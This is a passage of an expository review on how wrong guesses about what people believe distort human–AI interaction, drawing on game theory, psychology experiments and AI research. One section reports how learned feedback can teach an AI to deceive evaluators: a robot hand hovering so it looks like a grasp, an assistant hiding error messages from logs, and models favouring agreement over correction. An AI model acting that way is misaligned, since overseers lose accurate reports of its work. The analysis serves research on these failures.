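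Real behaviour also changes abruptly, because the delivery robot either takes a whole detour or none. In the k = 1 column, its guess falls below 4 after three rounds. It would then stop taking four-step detours, and Ana would see it go through the mud. A robot that learned from her this fast could break the loop by accident. Even a lasting shared belief of 3.8 wouldn't change what Ana expects when the route has one patch of mud. It would matter with three patches in a row and a ten-step detour. The robot itself would count the three patches as equal to 9 steps and go through, while somebody who believed 3.8 would count them as 11.4 and expect it to go round.

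The most important omission is conversation. Ana could ask the robot why it keeps taking detours, or she might know that it tries to do what people expect. Either would sharply reduce *a*, because she would stop treating the detours as evidence about mud.

### Stable behaviour with false beliefs

People can go on holding false beliefs because nothing they see contradicts them. Game theorists call one such situation a self-confirming equilibrium. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it, each player does what is best given her beliefs about how the others will act, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, because nobody sees that happen.

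This describes Ana and the robot once she has come to expect the detours on four-step days. The detours happen as she expects. Her false belief about the penalty for crossing mud would lead her to a wrong prediction only if the robot stopped adapting to her, which it doesn't. The robot thinks the muddy route would surprise her. That was false on the first day, but because the robot never took that route, it couldn't learn this from her reaction.

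An occasional experiment would expose a mistake of this kind. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study a harder problem, in which a player's beliefs can stay wrong however much she experiments because the truth is not among the possibilities she considers. They call her model misspecified. She still learns from experience, but at best she settles on whichever of her wrong theories fits the evidence most closely.

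They measure the fit with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For a single player it is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

Here x is an action, σ(x) is how often the player takes it, and y is what she sees afterwards. Q(y | x) is the true probability of seeing y after x, Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to theory θ, and the average E uses the true probabilities. K is zero if the theory gives the right probabilities for every action she takes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best given her beliefs, and she believes only theories with the lowest K. Because K depends on σ, the player's own behaviour affects which wrong theory looks best to her.

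Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn by Bayes' rule settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that players always settle. If one of a player's theories is exactly right about the situation as it has settled, the result is also a self-confirming equilibrium.

One of their examples concerns an instructor who praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and her remarks have no effect. But the students she criticises have mostly had an unlucky first attempt and tend to do better next time, while those she praises tend to do worse. She doesn't allow for this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. She then criticises some good performances as well, and only the damage to her reputation stops her from criticising more. If that damage is 1.81 for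 every standard deviation by which the performance was above average, their formulas give an equilibrium in which she criticises 84 per cent of performances and believes that praise makes the next one worse by 1.5 standard deviations.

A robot that treats Ana's belief as fixed, as Brooks and Szafir's method does during an encounter, can make a related mistake. Suppose that before each four-step day it asks which route she expects, and that it considers only two theories, that she has always believed 3 or that she has always believed 5. Her first few answers will favour 3. Once the detours have convinced her of 5, her answers will change, and as the new ones accumulate the second theory will fit best. The robot will then be right about what Ana believes now but wrong about how she came to believe it. Neither theory allows for the robot's own detours having changed her belief, so asking her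 again will not reveal the mistake.

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples has the same feature. A government thinks unemployment depends on inflation, when it depends on how far inflation differs from what the public expected. As long as the public's expectation doesn't change, the government's theory fits the data perfectly. The government's mistake is harmless because it chooses the same policy it would if it understood the economy, but the robot's mistake makes it take a detour on every four-step day.

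### How small a mistake can matter

In the loop model, a small error in the guess can leave only a small shared error as long as k is no greater than 1. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that this does not hold everywhere. The paper models a large population in which each person starts with some private information, for instance about the quality of a new product, and then learns by watching what others do. What people do depends on their beliefs and their tastes. They all eventually learn the truth if everybody is right about how tastes vary in the population, but if they are even slightly wrong about this, everybody can become certain of the same false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

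To see how this can happen, suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, that the product's true quality is 0.9, and that at first people judge it correctly. Tastes vary, so 10 per cent of people don't buy it. But everybody slightly underestimates how much tastes vary and expects only 9 per cent to hold back from a product this good. They conclude that the quality must be a little below 0.9, and a few more of them stop buying. The others notice this and lower their estimates again. The slide ends when the share of people who hold back matches the share that everybody expects:

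F̂(θ*) = F(θ*).

Here θ* is the taste of a person who can't decide whether to buy, F(θ*) is the true share of people whose taste for the product is weaker, and F̂(θ*) is what people believe that share to be. The true quality does not appear in this equation. Frick and colleagues call this kind of learning "decoupled" from the truth, because over time people rely less on their own early information and more on each other's behaviour, which reflects the truth only through what others believe.

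The same thing happens in the loop model at k = 1. The agent's signal, r + k(g − r), becomes g, so what Ana sees no longer depends on the true cost of mud. At any lower k, each round still contains some information about r, and the errors fade as long as the agent keeps revising its guess. Frick and colleagues find a similar contrast. A single person who slightly misreads a stream of signals directly from the truth ends up approximately right.

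Their result is about populations, so it doesn't apply directly to one robot and one person. It may be more relevant where many users learn what an assistant can do by watching how other users treat it. They also find that if the number of possible answers is finite, people still learn the truth as long as their mistake about tastes is small enough. The more possible answers there are, the smaller that mistake has to be.

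### Experiments on how people think others see them

Social psychologists have long studied self-fulfilling prophecies, a term that the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948. The closest human parallel to a second-order error is a false belief about whether another person likes you. In 1986, Curtis and Miller led some participants to believe that a conversation partner liked them and others to believe that the partner disliked them. Those who thought the partner liked them behaved more positively, for instance by revealing more about themselves, and expressed more liking for the partner. Their partners then came to like them more, which made the belief true.

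Stinson, Cameron and colleagues (2009), in *Deconstructing the "Reign of Error"*, looked for the behaviour that links expecting acceptance to being accepted. In a correlational study, they found that warmth explained the link better than four alternatives. People who expected acceptance acted warmly, and others accepted them. The researchers then ran an experiment on cues that made rejection seem less likely. According to *The Acceptance Prophecy*, an article about the research, 28 men took part, and the researchers told 14 of them that the woman they would meet was nervous. Such cues made socially pessimistic participants act more warmly and get on better.

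These experiments show that a guess about another person's opinion can change that opinion by changing how the guesser behaves. When a man expects acceptance and becomes friendlier, a woman who warms to him has learned something true about how he is behaving. In the notation of the loop model, r has changed as well as h. In Ana's case, however, the delivery robot's detours leave its cost for mud at 3, so her new belief is false.

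Wrong guesses about other people's opinions can also last without coming true. Boothby, Cooney and colleagues found in *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (2018) that people systematically underestimated how much their conversation partners had liked them, both among strangers in a laboratory and among first-year students getting to know their dorm mates. Their pessimism may have made them come across less well, but not enough to make their guesses true.

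*Thinking a date likes you makes you like them more* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a more recent study by Tissera and colleagues of 214 people at 12 speed-dating events in New Zealand. The study found evidence for only half of the loop. People who thought a date saw them favourably were more interested in that date, but the dates showed more interest in people who had correctly guessed how they came across. The researchers didn't control what participants believed, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear. For example, a date who is already interested may be easier to read.

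Researchers disagree about how strong self-fulfilling prophecies usually are. A 1986 review in *Science*, *Interpreting Interpersonal Behavior*, claimed "ample evidence" that people act on mistaken expectations in ways that seem to confirm them. Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, reviewed the later literature and concluded that such effects are real and occasionally powerful, but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He also found that people's perceptions of each other tend to be at least moderately accurate, so many apparent prophecies may be expectations that were right all along. Experiments that assign false expectations at random rule out this explanation, which makes Curtis and Miller's design more informative than the speed-dating data.

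The loop model predicts Jussim's conclusion if people usually have plenty of independent evidence about each other, or if expectations affect behaviour only a little. Both conditions may fail with an AI agent. Someone who has just met a robot has little other evidence about it, and a planner that conforms to its guess does so every time, whereas a nervous person may not always act nervous. On the other hand, people may take less notice of a machine's behaviour than of a snub from another person. We therefore can't tell from evidence about self-fulfilling prophecies between humans how large the effect would be with AI.

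### Experiments with AI systems

In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told some people that a conversational AI had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had none. All of them then talked to the same AI. People who thought it had a caring motive found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its task. The researchers also reported signs of a feedback loop, in which the user and the AI reinforced the user's starting belief over a short time.

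This experiment is closer to Ben's case than to Ana's. The researchers gave people a belief about the AI, and the conversation may have helped maintain it, just as the robot's detours maintain Ben's belief that mud costs 5. The experiment did not give the AI a false guess about what its user believed. Conversational systems have changed a lot since 2023, so these effects may be larger or smaller now.

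Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, come closer to testing a complete cycle. In their experiments with 1,401 people, AI systems amplified biases in human judgement, and people who interacted with these systems became more biased themselves. They call this a "snowball effect", in which small errors of judgement grow into much larger ones. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

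In the loop model, amplification by the AI is like a k above 1. People's view of the AI seems to affect a, the rate at which they learn from it. The Debrief reported that participants were less likely to change their judgements when the researchers told them that another person had made the AI's decisions. Glickman also told the outlet that accurate AI systems could improve people's judgements. The experiments show that errors can grow as they pass between people and AI systems, but not that this happens to beliefs about the AI itself. Participants were judging other things, such as emotions, and the AI was not estimating what they believed about it.

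Dohnány and colleagues, in a perspective article about chatbots and mental health, propose that something similar can happen over long conversations, as a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and a user's cognitive biases reinforce each other. They call this bidirectional belief amplification and suggest that it can strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and deepen the sense of a relationship with the chatbot. That sense is partly a belief about the AI, so their framework covers something very like Ana's loop. The framework is so far a proposed explanation, not an experimental result.

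The experiments cover different parts of the loop:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis and Miller | Whether people thought a partner liked them | Their behaviour, then the partner's liking | From a guess to behaviour, and from behaviour to the other person's view |
| Stinson and colleagues (experiment) | Cues about the risk of rejection | The warmth of pessimistic people and how they got on | The same two links |
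| Hanni and Zhang | Which taxi schedule people watched | What people thought about the traffic | From behaviour to the person's belief |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | What people heard about the AI's motives | How people saw the AI | The person's side only, with signs of reinforcement |
| Glickman and Sharot | Interaction with AI systems or with people | People's own judgements | A repeated cycle, but not about beliefs concerning the AI |

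Hanni and Zhang's taxi experiment provides the most direct evidence about an agent that conforms to expectations, but its planner was right about what people expected.

None of these studies gave an AI agent a false guess about how its user saw it and then tracked both the guess and the user's belief over several rounds. An experiment could do this by randomly giving the agent a true or false guess, and having it act on the guess with half of the users and ignore it with the rest. The researchers would ask users what they believed about the agent before the first round and at intervals afterwards, and show the agent their answers in only some groups. If users' beliefs moved towards a false guess only when the agent acted on it, that would show that the agent's behaviour caused the change. The groups in which the agent saw the answers would show whether it corrected its guess faster than users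 adopted it.

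## Feedback read through a wrong guess

On a four-step day, the delivery robot takes its needless detour. Ana, who didn't see which way it came, says "Good route". She assumes it came through the mud, so she is praising the short trip. The robot thinks she expected a detour, so it records her comment as praise for detours.

Ana's words are clear, but what the robot can learn from them depends on what she believes about it. She praises what she thinks it did, and any instruction she gave would depend on what she thinks it can do. If she is trying to teach it, she will also choose her words and actions to suit how she thinks it learns. In the examples so far, the robot's goals stayed fixed while it explained itself or behaved badly, but when an agent learns its goals from people, a wrong guess about their beliefs can change those goals.

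### Teaching the robot or just walking past it

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a person walk to a goal in order to find out whether it may walk on grass. It already knows that pavement is fine. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A literal person simply acts well by her own standards. If grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, she picks either.
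- A pedagogic person chooses the route that will best teach a literal robot. If grass is allowed, she always walks on it.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot calculates a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, because a literal person would use the pavement half the time even if it were. A pedagogic robot concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed.

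Somebody who doesn't know that the robot is learning from her has no reason to teach it. The choice between a literal and a pedagogic reading is therefore a guess about what she believes about the robot, and either guess can be wrong. To compare the mistakes, the next table charges the robot the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer, averaged over cases where grass is allowed and cases where it isn't. (The scoring rule is chosen for illustration.)

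| Person | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

A robot loses little by reading a teacher literally, since it only learns less than it could. Mistaking an ordinary walker for a teacher does more harm, because the robot then finds a message in a choice that had none.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every task where the person and the robot share a payoff. Call the literal and pedagogic person H₀ and H₁, the literal and pedagogic robot R₀ and R₁, and the shared payoff U. The proof takes three lines:

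1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

Together these give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so the literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as the pedagogic robot with a literal person. This holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as she does no worse than if she weren't trying to teach.

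The proof is short because it compares pairs, but a robot can choose only its own half of a pair, not the person's. The robot can conclude that the literal reading has the better worst case. If it knows roughly what share of people are pedagogic, it may still do better on average with the pedagogic reading. In the grass example, the two readings have the same average penalty when 60 per cent of people are pedagogic, and above that the pedagogic reading has the lower average penalty.

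### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tried both robots on data from a 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Participants earned two cents a point. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would count towards their bonus. People in the teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which makes sense only as a demonstration.

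The robots had to infer the rules from these moves. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse when people were literal than the literal robot did when people were teaching, as the proof requires. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, but that difference was not significant, so it is safest to say that the literal robot did at least as well.

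The first line of the proof fails here only because the pedagogic robot's model of a teacher didn't match the people who were actually teaching, so the robot was no longer the best response to them. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the theory of teaching exactly, the pedagogic robot performed better, as expected.

Milli and Dragan looked for the mismatch person by person. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. The rest may have ignored the learner or taught in a way the model doesn't describe. When the researchers simulated a population in which only 70 per cent taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

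That explains only part of the result, because even at 90 per cent the simulated pedagogic robot was still ahead of the literal one. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. The researchers think the better reason to prefer the literal reading is that it seems to suffer less from mistakes the designer hasn't thought of. The evidence comes from one simple task, though, and participants had another person in mind as the learner. People might teach a robot more or less deliberately.

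### Why a better prediction can be a worse reading

Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of how people behave, but the robot inferred the rules no more accurately than before. In the new model, people mix literal and pedagogic moves. It predicted the teaching group far better than either pure model did, and an even mixture fit best across the whole group.

They also prove that a better predictor can be worse at inferring what people want. In their example a person has one of two aims, which we can call A and B, and the robot sees one of three actions. The robot assumes that both aims are equally common. Its records contain nine cases:

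| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with aim A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cases with aim B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities for aim A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model's probabilities for aim B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model's probabilities for aim B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the records exactly, and makes them four times as likely as the second model does. But actions 1 and 3 give the aim away under either model, so the inference depends entirely on action 2. The first model treats action 2 as uninformative and gives each aim a probability of a half. Over the three cases with action 2, it gives the true aims a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. The second model leans towards B, and gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. (The paper misprints this last value as 8/81, which would reverse the result.)

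The second model wins here partly by luck. Aim B is twice as common as aim A in the records, which the robot doesn't know, and the second model's exaggeration happens to make up for that. If the robot knew how common each aim was, the first model would infer better as well as predict better. The general point survives, because the probability of an aim and an action together can be split in two:

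P(aim) × P(action | aim) = P(action) × P(aim | action).

A model's predictions can improve if it estimates the first factor on the right, how often people do each thing, more accurately, even if it estimates the second, what each action reveals about their aims, less accurately. A designer who compares models of Ana only by how well they predict her walks could therefore choose the one that is more wrong about her aims.

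### Praise as a message

Praise raises a similar problem. Suppose Ben is training the delivery robot to reach a new loading bay five steps away. He says "good" whenever it moves closer and says nothing when it moves back. He means this as information, roughly "that's the way". If the robot treats each "good" as a point to collect, going straight to the bay earns it 5 points, while stepping forward and back for 100 steps earns it 50.

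The robot in this invented example has mainly misjudged what Ben thinks his praise will do, rather than which behaviour he wants. Ben believes the robot is trying to learn the route from him. A robot that knew this would take each "good" as evidence about the route and go straight to the destination. Ben could also prevent the problem by subtracting a point for every step back, but he has no reason to while he thinks of praise as a way to tell the robot something.

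Language models may already have assumptions about what feedback means. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model has to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". In each round it either agrees with the user or corrects them, then receives a score of 0 or 1. The experiment assumes that training on human feedback has left current models with a tendency to equate satisfaction with agreement, so the prompt adds no bias and tells the model to look at what has earned a reward. A model with a strong enough assumption of this kind might rarely correct users, and would then see little evidence that some of them want to know when they are wrong.

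### The evaluator who thinks she saw a grasp

Feedback also goes wrong when the evaluator is mistaken about what the agent has just done. In the robot-hand experiment that Lang and Forré cite, hovering in front of the ball looked like a grasp. We can use invented numbers to trace what an agent would learn from the misplaced rewards.

Suppose the hand grasps the ball in one attempt out of four, and the evaluator can see when it fails. She gives 1 point for every grasp and nothing otherwise, so real attempts earn 0.25 points on average. If the hand hovers between the camera and the ball, she mistakes this for a grasp and gives it 1 point each time.

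An agent that assumes she saw the hovering concludes that she likes hovering. It hovers again, she is fooled again, and it gets another point. Each point matches the agent's prediction, so it has no reason to revise its view of what she wants or what she saw.

Her view of the agent changes as well. After 20 genuine attempts she has seen 5 grasps, and correctly thinks that the hand succeeds 25 per cent of the time. In the next 20 rounds the hand only hovers, but she mistakes each hover for a grasp. She now counts 25 grasps in 40 attempts and thinks the rate is 62.5 per cent. The agent's misreading of her feedback has misled her about its ability, and she may look less carefully at the hand because it seems to be getting better.

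This differs from Ana's loop, in which the false guess eventually comes true. Here the evaluator never comes to believe that the hand is hovering, but the agent keeps its false guess because her feedback never contradicts it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this error in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs or behaviours, an algorithm infers a scoring rule that would explain their choices, and the AI learns to score well. The researchers assume that a person prefers what she saw in o to what she saw in o′ with probability

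1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))).

Here V(o) is the average value to her of everything she thinks might have happened, given what she saw, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. The standard algorithm ignores her beliefs and assumes she saw everything, so in effect it learns how good the behaviour looks.

An AI that optimises for this can fail in two ways, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it does worse work in order to look less bad, like a PhD student who spends his whole weekly hour with his adviser proving how much work he did, leaving no time to plan the next step. Suppose a given situation always looks the same to the evaluator, and compare two AIs, one that is best by the learned scores but not by the true ones, and one that is best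 by the true scores but not by the learned ones. Lang and colleagues prove that the first must show at least one of these failures relative to the second.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and an evaluator who reads only a log. In the first, the assistant can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator may suspect that the assistant either skipped installing it or hid a failure. If she isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on long, tedious logging. If she is too suspicious when the log has no message, the assistant learns to produce the long logs. The same training algorithm causes both problems, which differ in what the evaluator believes about the assistant.

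Lang and colleagues also consider the unrealistic case of an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI tends to behave. In that case, the gap between real and apparent value vanishes on average. An evaluator who knew that the hand hovered every time would give it no credit, however convincing the video. The less accurate the evaluator's model of the agent, the more the agent needs to know about that model to learn from her.

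### What a belief model can recover

To use a human belief model, as Lang and Forré propose, an agent needs some way to represent what the evaluator believes. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues used probabilities over every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré think this is unrealistic, and assume instead that people judge behaviour by a limited set of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Their model has four parts:

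- Ω is the set of features that the person cares about.
- Λ records how strongly each feature is really present in each thing the agent could do.
- ℰ records how strongly the person believes each feature is present in each thing she observes.
- V is the set of values that she might attach to the features, given anything the agent knows in advance.

Her score for an observation is a sum over its features, where each feature's value to her is multiplied by how strongly present she believes it to be. The true worth of a behaviour is the same sum with the real strengths instead of the believed ones. The agent knows the scores and the belief model, and has to work out the values.

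One example concerns a child called Alice, who scores four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

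Only one set of values produces these scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four scores are therefore enough to predict how much Alice will like any other story, as long as these are the features she cares about and the agent knows how she sees them.

Often the scores don't settle the matter. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences that remain possible between the worth the agent infers and the true worth, and prove that it equals

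Amb = Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ V).

ker(ℰ) is the set of changes to the person's values that would leave all her scores the same. Intersecting it with V keeps only the changes that fit what the agent already knows about her values. Applying Λ gives the effect of those changes on the worth of the agent's real behaviour. If the effect is always zero, the model is complete and the feedback is enough. Otherwise, more feedback on the same observations will not help.

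The robot hand shows why knowing the evaluator's belief may not be sufficient. Let the features be "holding the ball" and "close to the ball", and suppose there are two clips of the same hovering hand, one filmed from the front and one from the side:

| Clip | What really happened | What the evaluator believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Close, not holding | Close and holding | 1 |
| Side | Close, not holding | Close, not holding | 0 |

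From the front clip alone, an agent that knows she saw a grasp can work out only that holding and closeness are worth 1 together. She might care only about holding, or only about closeness. Either would explain her score and make a real grasp worth 1, since a grasp involves both. But hovering would be worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the agent can't tell whether hovering is good. The side clip settles this. She gave closeness alone a score of 0, so holding must be worth 1.

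Lang and Forré give a similar example with code. An evaluator misses a security hole in one piece of code, and none of the other code she sees has one. Her scores then contain no information about how much she minds security holes, and an AI could infer that she likes such holes. If she also scores code with a hole she notices, the AI can tell how much she minds them, even if she still misses the first hole, as long as the AI knows that she misses it.

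### When the belief model is only roughly right

Nobody can write down exactly what an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré think an agent only needs a belief model that covers the true one. This means that for any values the person might have in the true model, some values in the agent's model give the same scores and the same worth to every behaviour. They prove that if the agent's model covers the true one and is also complete, any values that reproduce the person's scores will give the correct worth to everything the agent could do.

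The agent's model can therefore contain more than it needs, but not less. If the agent adds "moving slowly" to the robot hand's features and the evaluator doesn't care about speed, it can give speed a value of zero. But an agent that assumes the evaluator always saw what really happened will expect her to give both clips of the hovering hand the same score, whatever her values are. It can't represent an evaluator who gives one clip 1 and the other 0, so its model doesn't cover hers.

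Extra features may also mean that the agent needs more varied feedback, because a covering model has at least as much ambiguity to remove as the true model. With speed on the list, the agent would need to see how the evaluator scores fast and slow movements before it could rule out that she was rewarding speed.

Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might provide covering belief models in practice, because the models' internal representations may already contain the features that people use. Their argument relies on the hope that a linear translation exists from the AI's features to the person's, both for the real events and for her beliefs about each observation. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment on this.

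Lang and colleagues had already asked what happens if the assumed beliefs are slightly off. They prove that when there is no ambiguity and the errors in the assumed beliefs are small enough, the error in the inferred worth is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q.

ρ is a limit on how wrong the assumed beliefs are, ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true values, and Q is a number that depends on how clearly the person's beliefs separate one outcome from another. Halving the error in the beliefs therefore halves the limit on the error in the values.

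That is reassuring, but "small enough" and Q can hide a lot. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 to an evaluator and hovering is worth 0. She watches two clips and scores each by how likely she thinks it is that she saw a grasp. The agent tries to recover both values from the two scores, and its guesses about her beliefs are wrong by 10 and 5 percentage points:

| Her real confidence that each clip shows a grasp | What the agent assumes | Inferred worth of a grasp | Inferred worth of hovering |
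|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 80% and 25% | 1.15 | −0.12 |
| 90% and 80% | 80% and 85% | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The agent's guess is off by an equally small amount in both rows. In the first, the evaluator sees a clear difference between the clips, so the error is harmless and the agent gets her values nearly right. In the second, the clips look much the same to her, and the agent gets the direction of that small difference wrong. It concludes that hovering is worth five times as much as a grasp, when she actually prefers the grasp.

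In a first test, Lang and colleagues trained AIs on four versions of the software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while a method that used the evaluator's actual beliefs found it in three versions. In the fourth, the AI kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI hides errors, so the AI could learn from the feedback only an average of what the evaluator thought of the two behaviours. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too. The results show that modelling beliefs can help, but the problems were deliberately tiny, and nobody had to estimate what the evaluator believed.

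### Instructions for abilities the robot lacks

The tea drinker of Mechergui and Sreedharan gave her robot a plan for fetching good tea leaves that involves climbing a ladder, which it can't do. To recover what she wants, their goal alignment method takes these steps:

1. Run her plan in the robot's copy of her model, where the robot can climb, and list everything that is true at the end.
2. If the robot can make the whole list true in its own way, do that without asking anything.
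3. Otherwise, ask her about one item at a time, starting with the item whose answer would be most useful.
4. Stop when the robot can achieve everything she has said she needs together with everything it hasn't asked about, or when it finds that it can't achieve what she needs.

The robot's questions have to be specific. If it asked whether tea was all she wanted, she would probably say yes, because she takes so much for granted. For example, nobody who asks for tea would think to add that it should contain water, so the robot can ask whether she would mind tea without water.

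To decide which items she probably cares about, the robot looks for a reason why her plan takes so much effort. The probability that she wants a fact f is proportional to

e^(−β × |C(π) − C(π_f)|),

where C(π) is the length of her plan, C(π_f) is the length of the shortest plan, in her model, that achieves both f and the goal she stated, and β measures how closely people stick to efficient plans. Suppose her plan takes eight steps. If the good leaves also need eight but any old cup of tea needs four, then with β at 1 the good leaves get a weight of 1. A fact that would be true of any cup gets a weight of 0.02. Having used the ladder scores well too, which is why the robot still has to ask about it.

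In ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, and in 13 of them the robot didn't need to ask any. The savings varied a lot in the others. The robot needed 6.7 questions out of a possible 24 in one problem with lifts, but 10.8 out of 12 in one logistics problem. The researchers simulated the users. They made each user's model by deleting random conditions and effects from the real one, gave the robot a copy of it, and had the user answer every question correctly.

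Their later method, expectation alignment, applies the idea to rewards. The robot takes the reward function the person wrote and works out how she would expect a robot to behave if it maximized that function. She might want the states she expects it always to visit, and might want to avoid those she expects it never to visit. The robot then uses its own model to look for a plan that visits every state in the first group and none in the second. If no such plan exists, it finds the smallest set of compromises and asks her about the states involved.

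On grids with up to 144 squares, this took between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and less than four minutes of computing. The researchers compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as a clue to the person's true reward. That method's plans broke between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, but the comparison was uneven because it couldn't ask questions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) continues this work, focusing on subgoals that people leave unstated because they picture the task differently from the agent.

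### When the robot corrects a mistake the user hasn't made

Both methods guarantee that the user gets what she wants whenever the robot can provide it, but they assume that the robot knows what she believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan's example with two switches shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the left switch really leads to the safe state and the right one to the unsafe state. A supervisor wants the safe state and attaches a reward to whichever switch she believes leads there.

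| | The robot assumes she knows the switches | The robot assumes she has mixed them up |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows the switches and rewards the left one** | Presses left: safe | Presses right: unsafe |
| **She has mixed them up and rewards the right one** | Presses right: unsafe | Presses left: safe |

The bottom row is the case that motivated the method. The top right cell is Ana's problem with higher stakes. The supervisor has no misconception and gives a correct instruction, but the robot reinterprets it to allow for a mistake she hasn't made. A simpler robot that just followed the reward would have been safe.

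The robot wouldn't ask her first, either. Under expectation alignment, it asks questions only if it can't satisfy everything it thinks the person expects. In the model it attributes to her, the left-hand switch leads to the unsafe state, so it concludes that she wants it to reach that state. In its own model, it can easily do that, and avoid the other state, by pressing the right-hand switch. It therefore thinks it can satisfy her expectations and goes ahead.

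A robot could instead keep a list of the beliefs its user might have. Sreedharan and colleagues do this by marking some facts about the user's model as known and others as possible. If k facts are uncertain, there are 2ᵏ candidate models, so ten uncertain facts give 1,024. The method assumes that one of these candidates is right. If the robot has wrongly marked an eleventh fact as known, all 1,024 are wrong, and an answer that rules out half of them leaves only wrong ones. The robot may even become confident in whichever wrong candidate best fits the user's answers, as in the equilibria of Esponda and Pouzo.

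If the robot marked more facts as uncertain, it would be less likely to leave out the truth. But each extra fact doubles the number of candidates. As with Lang and Forré's covering models, the same feedback then leaves more unresolved, so the robot has to ask more questions or act without knowing which candidate is right.

A missing candidate can also keep the robot from asking the right question. Suppose the tea drinker believes that the jar on the top shelf holds good leaves, but every model the robot considers has her believing that it holds decaf. When the robot runs her plan, it gets a cup of decaf and a ladder by the cupboard, so those two things make up its list of what she might want. It can't use the ladder, so it asks whether the ladder matters, and she says no. It can get decaf from a lower cupboard, so it stops asking and makes her a cup. It never asks about good leaves because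 they were never on the list.

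## Detecting that the guess is wrong

The tea drinker will probably taste the decaf and complain. None of the models the robot considered predicted a complaint, so hers would be its first chance to find out that it was wrong about her. An agent can't inspect a person's beliefs, but any guess about them predicts how she will probably act, answer or object. Behavior that the guess made unlikely is evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the right guess would have predicted, and often both guesses predict the same thing.

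### Questions that separate two beliefs

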